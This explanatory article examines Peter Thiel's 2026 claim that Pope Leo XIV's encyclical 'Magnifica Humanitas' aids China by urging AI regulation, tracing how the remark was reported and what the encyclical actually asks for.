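# Peter Thiel's claim that Pope Leo XIV serves Communist China by calling for AI regulation

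## Peter Thiel, Pope Leo XIV and the dispute over AI regulation

Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, and Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, disagree about whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence. In May 2026 Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a long teaching letter calling for such regulation. According to National Catholic Reporter's summary, Thiel replied on 30 June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, that the pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists", because American policymakers might listen to him and Chinese leaders probably would not. His remark relies on a common argument, also made by the American president, that rules on AI would slow the United States down and help China.

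### Thiel and his interests

Thiel co-founded PayPal, the online payments company, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In 2003 he helped found Palantir Technologies, which sells software for combining and analysing large amounts of data, and he now chairs its board.

Palantir's first customers were American intelligence agencies, which used its software in counterterrorism. It later sold to companies too, but governments still supplied 54% of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator. One of its products, Gotham, helps armed forces and spy agencies plan missions. Another, launched in 2023, connects a customer's own data to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir buys access to these models from other companies rather than building its own. Some of its government work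 is contentious in the United States. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, written on behalf of the city's pension funds, concerns the firm's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, including those with its immigration enforcement agency.

In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's sales to American companies ($984 million) passed its sales to the American government ($953 million) for the first time (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). But its government business had also nearly doubled in a year, so the company is hardly moving away from the state.

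Thiel owns 98 million Palantir shares, according to the company's April *Proxy Statement* (2026). That is about 4% of the company and carries 7.9% of the votes. Thiel and two other founders also placed a special class of stock in a trust, which brings their combined voting power to just under half. Gerut put Palantir's value at $430 billion in early November, and at that price Thiel's shares would be worth between $17 and $18 billion. Fortune (2026) noted in a February report on the company's filings that he has a plan to sell up to 2 million shares, about a fiftieth of his holding, by March 2027.

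His other large interest is his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, which is more directly exposed to AI regulation because it owns stakes in companies that build the models. In February 2026 it co-led, with other investors, a $30 billion round for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). It has also invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as part of a strategy that Kruppa's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* described as putting large sums into few companies. In May the firm raised another $6 billion, including $1.5 billion from its own managers and staff, Thiel among them, according to Bloomberg's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026).

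So a law that seriously slowed American AI development would probably cost Thiel money. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. His hostility to regulation is also much older than these investments. A July profile in Fortune (2026) describes years of columns, books, speeches and funding decisions aimed at weakening the international bodies and rules that govern technology and climate.

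Thiel is also a well-connected political donor. He backed Donald Trump early, when few people in Silicon Valley would. He has closer ties to Vice President JD Vance, who once worked for Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded. In 2022, Thiel gave $15 million to a political committee supporting Vance's Ohio Senate campaign. Vance is a Catholic convert, and his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, credits Thiel as a major figure in his conversion, according to National Catholic Reporter. Thiel is a Protestant and the son of evangelical parents, according to The Advocate.

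### Leo XIV and the authority of an encyclical

Leo XIV, formerly Robert Prevost of Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. He spent much of his career in Peru, as a missionary and later as a bishop, before the cardinals elected him in May 2025. In a speech that December, he urged his audience to "pause and reflect" on what AI might do to children, according to Bove (2026) in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*. His predecessor, Francis, had often spoken about the moral regulation of AI, and Leo gave the subject more prominence by making it the theme of his first encyclical.

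An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope to the Catholic Church and, in modern times, often to everyone else too. *Magnifica Humanitas* runs to 42,000 words in five chapters, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). Leo signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) points out that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that letter, Leo XIII took up the condition of workers in the new industrial economy, and later popes built a tradition of social teaching on it. The present pope took the same name and treats AI as an upheaval comparable to industrialization.

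An encyclical has considerable authority for Catholics, though less than outsiders sometimes suppose. It ranks well above most of what the Vatican publishes. The Church already had a document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, but that was a note from Vatican departments, and the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* treats a papal letter as having greater teaching authority. Under canon law, Catholics are expected to give the pope's teaching on faith and morals a "religious submission of the intellect and will", even where he does not claim to be infallible. They have usually felt freer to disagree on practical questions. A Catholic senator could accept everything Leo writes about human dignity and still think that a particular bill would do more harm than good.

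Non-Catholics have no obligation to follow the letter, although Leo plainly hopes that they will read it. When he presented it, he addressed "all members of the Church and of the human family", according to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page. An encyclical also does not bind any government, so it can change policy only by persuading a minister, a legislator or enough voters.

Vance is the obvious example of someone it might persuade, and Thiel may have worried about this well before Aspen. According to Letters from Leo's *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, Thiel told a private audience in San Francisco that he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and simply pray for him. The newsletter is partisan and relied on leaked recordings, so the claim needs some caution. If it is accurate, Thiel takes the pope's influence on American Catholics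 in office seriously.

### The AI race

In the dispute with the pope, the "AI race" is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable AI first. People also apply the phrase to the rivalry between companies. Kruppa reported that Thiel has told his investors that scale will decide who succeeds in that race.

The race metaphor is loose, because nobody has agreed on a finishing line. The winner might be the country with the most capable model at a given moment, or the one whose factories, hospitals and armed forces make the most use of AI, and those need not be the same country. The basic worry is that advanced AI may bring large military and economic advantages. If so, it matters who has it first, and anything that holds back one side helps the other.

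Opponents of regulation build on that worry. They argue that complying with rules takes developers time and money, and that rules may forbid some kinds of work altogether. If the United States regulates its companies and China adopts nothing similar, Chinese companies keep going at full speed and the American lead shrinks or disappears. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* attributes this reasoning to Thiel, who it reports as arguing that the pope's calls for regulation would slow American technology and give China an advantage.

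The argument appeals to people who dislike regulation, partly because they can make it without showing that AI is safe or that a proposed rule is badly drafted. People who fear AI can accept it too, if they think a dangerous technology is better in American hands than in Chinese ones. The argument also moves the debate from consumer protection, which regulators know well, to national security, where the consequences of a mistake look much worse.

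The race argument applies to one-sided restraint, in which a country slows or limits its AI development while its rival does not. Under conditional restraint, a country accepts limits only if its rivals accept them too and there is some way to check compliance. The race argument works against conditional restraint only if China would refuse such a deal or cheat on it.

### The US government's position

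In mid-2026 the American government agreed with Thiel on AI regulation. Trump had cancelled his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. In July 2025 his administration published a policy plan, *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove regulation that held developers back. Trump has also repeatedly rejected calls for wide-ranging global governance of AI, warning that it could hold the country back against China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The White House had therefore already rejected what Leo called for when he published his encyclical.

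Trump's tone on AI changed unevenly over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

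On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, also uses "globalist", in Russian.

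The difference matters because opposing "robust" regulation would mean opposing strict laws at home as well as abroad, which would seem inconsistent with Trump's remark about guardrails two weeks earlier. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international control and may still accept some domestic rules. "Globalist" seems more likely. It suits a speech to foreign leaders, and Trump immediately added that "we won't allow that to happen", which makes more sense about a scheme that others might impose. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also supports this reading.

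On either reading, Trump changed his position on whether AI has dangers that somebody must manage, but hardly changed it on whether the world should manage them together. He still judged AI policy by how it affected competition with China, and even his support for guardrails was conditional on not falling behind. Washington was willing to restrict AI when the restriction applied to China. Days before the Shenzhen speech, Business Standard noted, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

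### Friction before June 2026

Thiel and the Vatican had been at odds for months before Aspen, mostly over religion. They had been closer in 2023, when the Catholic University of America hosted Thiel for a talk on the French thinker René Girard (America Magazine, 2026). In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ in Christian teaching, who in Thiel's version takes power by promising safety from dangers such as AI. By the following March he had also made headlines by calling Leo "a woke American pope", according to The Advocate. That month he gave the lectures in Rome, a few streets from the Vatican, to an invited audience with no press. Winfield (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* that the Catholic universities first associated with the event all denied any official part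 in it. CNN's Lamb wrote in *Peter Thiel's secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate* that the Vatican and the pope treated the visit with caution. Others in the Church were blunter. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised both Francis and Leo on AI, called Thiel a political theologian in an essay and said his theories "radicalized" Western ideas of individuality, progress and competition. *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, accused him of wanting to replace democracy with rule by a very rich elite, and complained that his description of the Antichrist would fit "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress", Bove reported. Leo published his encyclical two months later.

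## What Thiel said, how it was reported and who responded

### The panel at Aspen

The Aspen Ideas Festival is a summer festival of talks and debates in Colorado. In 2026 it celebrated the 250th anniversary of the United States and also covered AI, the economy and the fate of democracy, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Ideas Festival looks at America's past 250 years, and its future* (2026). Thiel spoke on Tuesday 30 June, the day before the festival ended. His session was titled "Humanity at the End of History", according to ChinaTechNews' *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Acting as a 'Chinese Communist Agent'* (2026), and he shared it with Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued in 1989 that the long contest between systems of government might be ending in a victory for liberal democracy.

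The session was not recorded, but reporters could take notes. The wording of Thiel's remark comes from those notes, so his tone and what he said just before and after the quoted phrases can't be checked against an official recording.

CNN published *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) two days later. In the opening sentence, Walters wrote that Thiel had accused Leo of "inadvertently serving as" a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. Walters put only "Chinese communist agent" in quotation marks, so "inadvertently" is the reporter's word, and Thiel may or may not have used it. CNN also quoted the phrase "working for the Chinese Communists" and put it in the headline.

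Thiel evidently did say "Chinese communist agent", but CNN's opening sentence does not quote his full sentence. He could have said that the pope was an agent, was in effect an agent, or might as well be one. "Inadvertently" is probably still a fair summary, given his argument. National Catholic Reporter, which gives a fuller account of CNN's report, says Thiel reasoned that the encyclical might influence American policymakers but that Chinese leaders were unlikely to heed it, so it threatened to slow only one side in the "race between the U.S. and China". That argument does not require Leo to have had contact with Beijing, sympathized with communism or even thought about China.

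The accounts differ slightly on whom Thiel thought the pope might influence. National Catholic Reporter names policymakers. CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV de actuar como "agente comunista chino"* (2026), a shortened Spanish version of the CNN story, names the West as a whole. Novruz's Azerbaijani report, *Billionaire Peter Thiel believes that Pope Leo XIV serves as a "Chinese communist agent"* (2026), names American policy and public opinion. These are all paraphrases, so it's hard to know how broad a claim Thiel was making. The breadth matters because a pope who might sway a few Catholic officials is a much smaller obstacle to American AI than one who might turn voters in several countries against it.

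Most accounts say the audience laughed after "working for the Chinese Communists", while CNN Chile places the laughter after the remark about an agent. ChinaTechNews treated the line as a joke and a deliberate provocation, and wrote that it landed "because it sounded outrageous". Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, told National Catholic Reporter that the remarks seemed "designed more to provoke than engage". But Thiel later repeated the argument, without the laughter, which suggests that he believed it and had put it in a form that would get a laugh.

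### The rest of the discussion

Besides criticizing the pope, Thiel warned of a "democratic-socialist takeover" of the Democratic Party, according to CNN text quoted in *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (Lawyers, Guns & Money). CNN Chile adds that he played down the Republican Party's importance and said the country would be finished if the Democrats fell. When Fukuyama defended democratic institutions, Thiel replied that politics had gone mad because of deep technological stagnation, an old theme of his.

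He was harsher about the European Union. According to CNN Chile, he equated it with the rule of law and called it a bad AI, meaning a bureaucratic system that turns citizens into something like the background characters of a video game. He defended a strong American presidency against what he called the tyranny of lawyers. These remarks suggest that his quarrel with Leo was only partly about China. He seems to dislike any government by general rules, and Leo calls for more of it in the encyclical.

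In *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig 2028 Election*, a story for the right-wing site Gateway Pundit, Kew (2026) reported that Thiel called Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race" and could use its models to "rig the elections in 2028". Thiel thought Anthropic would "completely outwit" Elon Musk if Musk tried to counter this through X, his social network. CNN Chile instead reported that Thiel had accused the company, without evidence, of planning to rig the election. The two accounts leave it unclear whether he was warning about what Anthropic could do or accusing it of intending to do it. Anthropic declined to comment and referred reporters to an earlier blog post on election integrity and political bias.

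Thiel had a stake, through his venture firm, in the company he was describing. His claim also fits poorly with his remark about the pope, which assumes that a fast American AI industry is good for the United States. If the leading American company might steal a presidential election, some Americans would presumably want it to slow down, and they wouldn't be serving China by saying so.

Kew reported that Thiel also rejected the idea that Palantir was part of the "deep state", a supposed hidden government of permanent officials, and described its leaders as "loyal-dissident-type people". Thiel said that neither he nor Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, held a government security clearance.

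### How the remark spread

Within two weeks, outlets on several continents had reported the story. Much of the coverage cites CNN, so it is evidence of editors' interest in the remark more than independent confirmation of it.

On the American left, Common Dreams summarised CNN's report, and Raw Story ran the same text under a sharper headline, *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026). CNN's account does not support "melts down", since it describes Thiel getting laughs from a fairly friendly room. Asia Times also carried the text. The shared text keeps "inadvertently" but simplifies the argument. In this version, Thiel thinks the encyclical is dangerous because the United States could lose the race to China, and the pope is working for the Communists "by trying to tap the brakes" on AI. The summary omits the step about who would listen, so Thiel appears to object to any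 slowdown, whereas the argument CNN reported was about a slowdown on one side only.

The right-wing site Breitbart reported the remark without much enthusiasm. Nolan (2026), in *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent on AI*, called it Thiel's "most provocative statement" of the day and kept his qualifiers "inadvertently" and "unintentionally". He then quoted at length from an earlier Breitbart column that summarised the encyclical rather warmly, including its comparison of AI with the Tower of Babel. Gateway Pundit led with Anthropic instead, which may suit readers who are more concerned about Democrats than about the Pope.

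In Pakistan, The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026) had the mildest headline of the group, since a person can aid a country without meaning to. Its opening sentence was blunter, quoting Thiel as telling the audience that the pope "is working for the Chinese Communists" and leaving out his qualification. Novruz's report from Azerbaijan, published almost two weeks after the panel, included the qualification, the reasoning and the laughter in four short paragraphs.

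ChinaTechNews, an English-language site about China's technology industry, carried a story on the remark. The story's photograph and a link in its text lead to the International Business Times, so it was probably written for that outlet. It does not show how Chinese officials or readers reacted.

| Source | Date (2026) | What the headline has Leo doing | How the text qualifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
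| Walters, CNN | 2 July | "working for the Chinese Communists" | "inadvertently" |
| Raw Story | 3 July | "Working for Chinese communists" | "inadvertently" |
| Nolan, Breitbart | 3 July | "Serving as Chinese Communist Agent" | "inadvertently" |
| The News International | 3 July | "aiding China on AI" | not in the opening sentence |
| ChinaTechNews | 6 July | "Acting as a 'Chinese Communist Agent'" | "effectively" |
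| Novruz, AzerNEWS | 13 July | "serves as a 'Chinese communist agent'" | "unintentionally" |
| CNN Chile | July | acting as a Chinese communist agent (in Spanish) | inadvertently (in Spanish) |

All of these headlines, including CNN's, leave out the qualification, though most of the articles include it, often in the first sentence or two. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought Thiel had accused the pope of something like espionage, rather than complained about side effects.

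Later reports departed further from what Thiel said. National Catholic Reporter opened its July article by saying that Thiel had accused Leo of "being a Chinese communist agent", and restored "inadvertently" a few paragraphs later. Catholic Outlook moved the event to the beginning of July and wrote that Leo was "indirectly" working for the Communists, which differs from "inadvertently" because a person can help a government indirectly but on purpose. The same commentary discussed the remark alongside a speech in Shanghai in which Xi Jinping, China's president, called for global governance of AI, and added that influential Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere.

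### The Berlin interview

Thiel repeated the argument in September, this time in a recorded interview with Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the German media company Axel Springer. It came out on the podcast *MD Meets* on Thursday 24 September, the same day Thiel received the Axel Springer Award in Berlin. Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* for the technology site The Next Web, explained that Axel Springer owns Politico, which first reported the remarks, and Business Insider, which also covered them. Much of the early publicity therefore came from the company that was honouring Thiel. The podcast is public, so these quotations are easier to check than the ones from Aspen.

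Thiel said that "the Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope" but "there's a chance people in the U.S. will." He concluded that "in effect, the Pope's encyclical was working for the Communist party."

Thiel's Berlin argument is the Aspen one with some of the gaps filled in. The qualifier "in effect" is Thiel's own, whereas the earlier reports had only a journalist's "inadvertently". CNN reported him as saying at Aspen that Leo was working for the Communists, but in Berlin he said this of Leo's encyclical. The new version is easier to defend because a text can have effects that its author never wanted.

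Thiel's conclusion is still stronger than his premises allow. He claimed only "a chance" that Americans would listen, which implies at most a chance that China will benefit. Yet he described the encyclical as already working for the Party. According to Constantin's account of Politico's report, he expected the harm to come through heavy AI regulation in the United States and allied countries. In the quoted remarks, he did not point to any rule adopted because of the pope.

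Thiel then addressed the word "agent", which had caused most of the trouble. "I'm not saying he was an agent of the communists," he told Döpfner, but Leo was "at least acting as a useful idiot for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. "Useful idiot" is a Cold War insult for a well-meaning person whose acts serve a Communist government. Thiel was now suggesting that Leo was a fool rather than loyal to Beijing.

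Whether this was a retreat depends on the missing sentence from Aspen. If Thiel said there that Leo was an agent, he took it back in Berlin. If he said something closer to CNN's paraphrase, he was only clarifying it, and perhaps correcting the headlines. Constantin's article makes the change look larger than it may have been, because it describes the Colorado remark as a charge that the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent", without the word "inadvertently". It also dates that remark to July.

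In the same interview, Thiel blamed Americans, not Beijing, for the American backlash against AI. This fits his denial that Leo was an agent, since he was not alleging that China was running an influence campaign through the pope. If Americans had turned against AI for their own reasons, an encyclical could have added to the backlash but would hardly have caused it.

### Responses from the Vatican, Vance and commentators

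The Vatican did not respond when CNN asked for comment in July, according to CNN Chile. In September it did not respond to Politico or Business Insider either, Constantin reported. Little can be inferred from this silence, since a reply would have given the accusation more attention and the Vatican had already handled Thiel's visit to Rome with caution. The Vatican did continue the policy Thiel was attacking, and Constantin notes that it has expanded its AI campaign with an association called AI4Peace.

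Vance was in a more difficult position, as a Catholic with close ties to Thiel. Hale (2026), in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*, wrote on 25 September that the vice president "has said nothing". Christopher Hale runs *Letters from Leo*, a campaigning newsletter that had earlier published claims about Thiel's private advice to Vance. He counts the Berlin interview as Thiel's third attack on the pope. Hale was writing the day after the podcast appeared, so Vance had had little time to comment on his donor's interview. If Hale also had Aspen in mind, Vance had been silent for almost three months, which would be more significant.

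Hale's headline has "A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists" in quotation marks, but Constantin quotes the phrase as "useful idiot for the CCP". The headline seems to be the Berlin insult with the ending of the Aspen one.

Rober told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's influence on Catholic figures such as Vice President Vance "ought to inspire more concern than Thiel's own thought". Other scholars who spoke to the paper objected to the comparison of the pope to a Chinese agent. *Lawyers, Guns & Money*, a left-wing blog, complained that the former Silicon Valley plutocrats with the most influence on the Trump administration were "total lunatics", but did not discuss whether the encyclical would help China.

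## What the encyclical asks for

### The launch

Leo unveiled *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, and press photographs showed him shaking hands with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Politico Magazine's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) joked that the pope had joined "Team Anthropic", meaning that Leo, like the company, takes a position between people who want no restrictions on AI and people who want to stop its development.

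Olah, who identifies as an atheist, used the occasion to ask for more scrutiny of his own industry. He argued that AI companies have to make a profit, so it was "enormously important that there be people outside those incentives" to watch them closely and criticize them.

Some people distrusted the arrangement. David Lowery, a musician and professor, wrote on X that Anthropic was "trading on the moral authority of the church" before selling its shares to the public. Marko Jukic, an analyst at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, wrote that the pope was "aping" the ideas of Anthropic's founders.

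Lowery's suspicion is reasonable, since a company that already favours some regulation gains when a pope asks for it too. Jukic's claim is weaker, because a Vatican body was involved in a call for regulation before Anthropic was founded in 2021. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life held a conference in February 2020 that produced a joint statement urging "new forms of regulation". Executives from IBM and Microsoft signed it, along with politicians and United Nations officials.

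Others in Silicon Valley besides Anthropic's people also had a chance to contribute. Michelle Stephens, a friend of Thiel's who runs a Christian nonprofit for people in technology, told Politico Magazine that someone had approached her group about working on the encyclical. The group wasn't interested. "I think no one's really tracking it," she said a few days before it came out.

### Technology and private power

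Leo says in paragraph 9 of the letter that AI is neither evil in itself nor neutral, and he returns to the point in paragraph 104. He writes that technology takes on "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". The same model could help a doctor read a scan or help police follow dissidents, depending partly on who paid for it and what they wanted. Leo's list includes regulators, so he does not seem to exempt them from the problem.

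He then says that "the primary choice is not between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology". Instead, he offers a choice between two biblical building projects. The builders of Babel put up a tower to reach heaven and make themselves great, while the people of Jerusalem worked together to rebuild their city's walls. Both groups are building something, which suggests that he does not want to stop technological development.

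Leo first calls for regulatory tools in paragraph 5, where he also expresses concern about private power. Mathias Risse of Harvard quotes a passage in which Leo complains that large companies, not governments, control the platforms, the data and the computers that AI depends on. These companies therefore decide who gets access, what people see online and how far they can take part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Leo also objects to the environmental damage from data centres and to the concentration of computing resources among companies and billionaires, which could spread AI's benefits and harms unfairly. In paragraph 108, he asks for shared control of data so that a handful of firms do not hold all of it.

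Jon Stokes, a co-founder of an AI and media company who has studied early Christian history, told Politico Magazine that the pope and Thiel both worry about AI centralizing power. That seems right, which makes their quarrel more surprising. In these paragraphs Leo mostly fears companies that have outgrown governments, so he would strengthen governments. Thiel, judging by his remarks on the European Union, mostly fears governments and their rules, and he would strengthen companies.

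### Rules, oversight and a slower pace

The most practical demands are in paragraphs 105 to 107. The first is for accountability, meaning that people and institutions should have to answer for what their AI systems do. If a bank's software wrongly refused someone a loan, for example, somebody at the bank or at the company that made the software would have to explain the decision and put it right.

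Paragraph 106 calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and, at times, slower adoption of AI. Thiel has most reason to object to this passage and the one after it. But adoption means using AI in places such as schools, offices and hospitals, and it can slow down without slowing development, which is the work of making more capable models. For example, a school district could wait a year before giving pupils a chatbot while engineers in San Francisco train the next model at their usual pace.

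Slower adoption can slow development, because customers' money pays for it. If hospitals and banks across a country waited several years to adopt AI, AI companies would have less to spend on research. The country might also lose some of the economic advantage that people hope to gain from winning the AI race. But a request for slower adoption "at times" is much milder than a request to hold back the whole industry.

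Paragraph 107 is broader, because Leo wants politics to be able to slow AI down. Governments can have this power without using it often, just as drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market but still approve many others. How much Leo's proposal would slow AI would depend on how readily governments used the power, and someone who expects regulators to be timid or obstructive could reasonably fear a severe slowdown.

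David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still has considerable influence there, responded to the encyclical by suggesting that Leo wanted to "hand governments sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety", and that the result would be a surveillance state. Paragraphs 106 and 107 give him some support, since governments would gain authority. But he leaves out the demand for independent oversight, and he treats the power to delay a product as if it led naturally to the power to watch everybody, though a government can have either power without the other.

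### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110 Leo calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from armed, commercial and geopolitical competition and from monopoly control. The call therefore covers more than weapons and could apply to a company that makes only office software.

Leo objects to both monopoly and competition, although more competition is the usual remedy for a monopoly. He is probably thinking of competition in which each side tries to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, which produces a monopoly if anyone wins. Ordinary rivalry between firms over price or quality doesn't have to end this way, and a critic could fairly complain that the word "disarming" is too broad to distinguish the two kinds of competition.

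Leo also says in this paragraph that regulation alone is insufficient, a point that is easy to miss because news coverage mostly presents him as a pope who wants rules. His reason concerns what people are building AI for. He names the race for geopolitical dominance as a problem in its own right, and a law about testing or transparency can leave that race unchanged. Trump, for example, gave guardrails conditional support, but how strong they could be still depended on the race with China.

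Leo and Thiel disagree most directly about the AI race. Thiel takes the race as given and asks who will win, while Leo thinks the race itself is a mistake. Leo addresses the letter to the whole human family, including China as well as the United States, so he is asking every side for restraint. Thiel could reply that the restraint will still be one-sided if only one side heeds the letter.

Disarming would also be hard to verify, because paragraph 110 seems to mean a change of purpose at least as much as a change of law. A regulator can check whether a company has tested its model, but would find it much harder to check whether a company or country has stopped trying to dominate. A government could announce that it had left the race and carry on as before.

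### Weapons, diplomacy and international rules

The encyclical's fifth and last chapter deals with AI weapons and relations between states. Leo describes a crisis of multilateralism, the practice of many countries settling problems together through shared rules and institutions. He prefers diplomacy and criticizes "supposed political realism". Realists in international politics hold that states look after their own power and security, and that moral appeals rarely change what they do. Leo's use of "supposed" suggests that he thinks this outlook is less realistic than its followers believe.

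A realist would point out that Leo relies on the cooperation he says is in crisis. If countries can't agree about trade or borders, they may not agree about a technology their generals want. Leo could reply that he wrote because of the crisis. Either way, chapter five is more persuasive about what has gone wrong than about how to get the great powers to negotiate.

Leo wants civil society, citizens and the people who build AI to act, as well as governments and multilateral organizations, according to Cusimano Love (2026) in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, an article for an arms control journal. On this reading, Leo objects that all of them have left the important decisions to a technological elite. A parish group that questions its local hospital about AI would be doing part of what he asks, and so would an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon.

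According to the blog post *Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that Leo called for "rigorous international regulation". Leo wants countries to cooperate on AI and wants legal limits on it, and no single country can end the race he describes. Together, these points imply something close to NPR's phrase.

But "rigorous" suggests a worked-out scheme, and the same blog post, written from a conservative point of view, criticizes the letter for lacking one. It says "a fair criticism" can be made of any document that calls for international regulation without specifying how it would work. It adds that the phrase will probably mean different things in Brussels, Washington, Beijing and Geneva. Governments could respond with a treaty, a new agency with inspectors, or an agreement between existing national regulators to follow similar rules. These would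 differ enormously in how restrictive they were, and the letter doesn't specify which one Leo has in mind.

This vagueness is the basis of Thiel's strongest argument. Leo's demands for accountability, oversight and slower adoption are fairly concrete, and a single country could start on them right away. Ending the geopolitical race would require several governments to agree, and Leo leaves it to diplomacy to work out how. If American legislators followed the encyclical and did the easy part first, the United States would have new limits before there was any international agreement. Leo didn't ask for that result, but someone trying to follow his advice could produce it.

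Some Catholics object to the encyclical's support for international governance on different grounds. Under subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching, the smallest or most local body able to handle a matter should handle it. The Daily Signal, a conservative site, argued that this principle should make Catholics wary of centralized global regulation, which "would almost surely become a tool of the powerful". It warned that large companies and officials could form a "corporatist cartel", and cited the 2020 conference with IBM and Microsoft as an example of a danger that the Vatican had been slow to see. The Libertarian Catholic, a small site that found much of the encyclical thrilling, complained that Leo reaches "reflexively" for state regulation and international governance even though his own principles favor other approaches.

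Risse notes that Leo himself uses subsidiarity against companies that impose their systems on people "in an opaque and unilateral manner". The principle can support either side, because it holds that larger bodies should leave alone what smaller ones can manage but step in when smaller ones can't. A town council can decide whether its schools use a chatbot, but it can't do much about a model that a foreign company trains and sells in a hundred countries. The objection is stronger when it concerns who would control a global regulator. The Daily Signal's worry that powerful companies could capture such a regulator is close to Leo's own concern about corporate power.

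### Is the letter against AI?

Thiel's criticism alone might give the impression that Leo is simply against AI, and some of the encyclical supports this. Leo wants politicians to be able to slow AI down, thinks some institutions should adopt it later than they could, and complains about the data centres it runs on. He also objects to the competition that drives much of the spending on AI. If companies and governments stopped trying to beat each other, they would probably build powerful models more slowly, whatever Leo thinks of the models themselves.

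"Anti-AI" describes Leo poorly, since he says that the choice is not between yes and no. *American Reflections on Magnifica Humanitas*, from the LPE Project, a group that studies law and political economy, calls the letter "a blueprint for promoting AI's best applications, while reducing its harms". Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who spoke at the launch, expected it to frustrate people who want profit and competition without limits. But she also thought that people who are "radically pessimistic" about technology would find it a little too optimistic. Rowlands had reason to be kind because the Vatican had invited her to speak, but it is hard to see why a pessimist would find an anti-AI letter too optimistic.

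A better label, "anti-centralized-power", came from a Lawfare discussion two days after the launch. One of the two speakers, Christopher Hale of *Letters from Leo*, is not neutral about this pope, but the phrase fits the text. It covers the passages on private companies and shared data, as well as the attack on geopolitical dominance by states. It fits the demand for more regulation less well, because regulation requires giving power to a regulator.

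Ahmari (2026) argued in the magazine UnHerd that the encyclical "only incidentally concerns" the promise and danger of AI. That overstates the case, because many of the encyclical's 245 paragraphs discuss AI and its practical demands are about AI. But Leo's worries about work, war and concentrated wealth do long predate chatbots.

### Dean Ball's criticism

The sharpest criticism of the letter that week came from Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration who is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'* names Sacks, Doug Burgum and Raymond Arroyo as other critics, and says the men who own the leading AI companies said nothing.

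Ball told Politico Magazine that the encyclical was weak and "a deeply anti-American screed in favor of technocratic regulation of artificial intelligence". He said it was extremely political and not very religious, "a document basically about European technocratic regulation, and why that's good". Ball, a Christian who doesn't attend church regularly, said this wasn't what he needed from the Church.

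He has a point about the regulation. The European Union already regulates AI through legal frameworks and independent oversight. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for companies and has public authorities supervise them. Paragraphs 105 to 108 are largely consistent with this approach. Independent oversight would also need experts, and "technocratic" usually means rule by experts.

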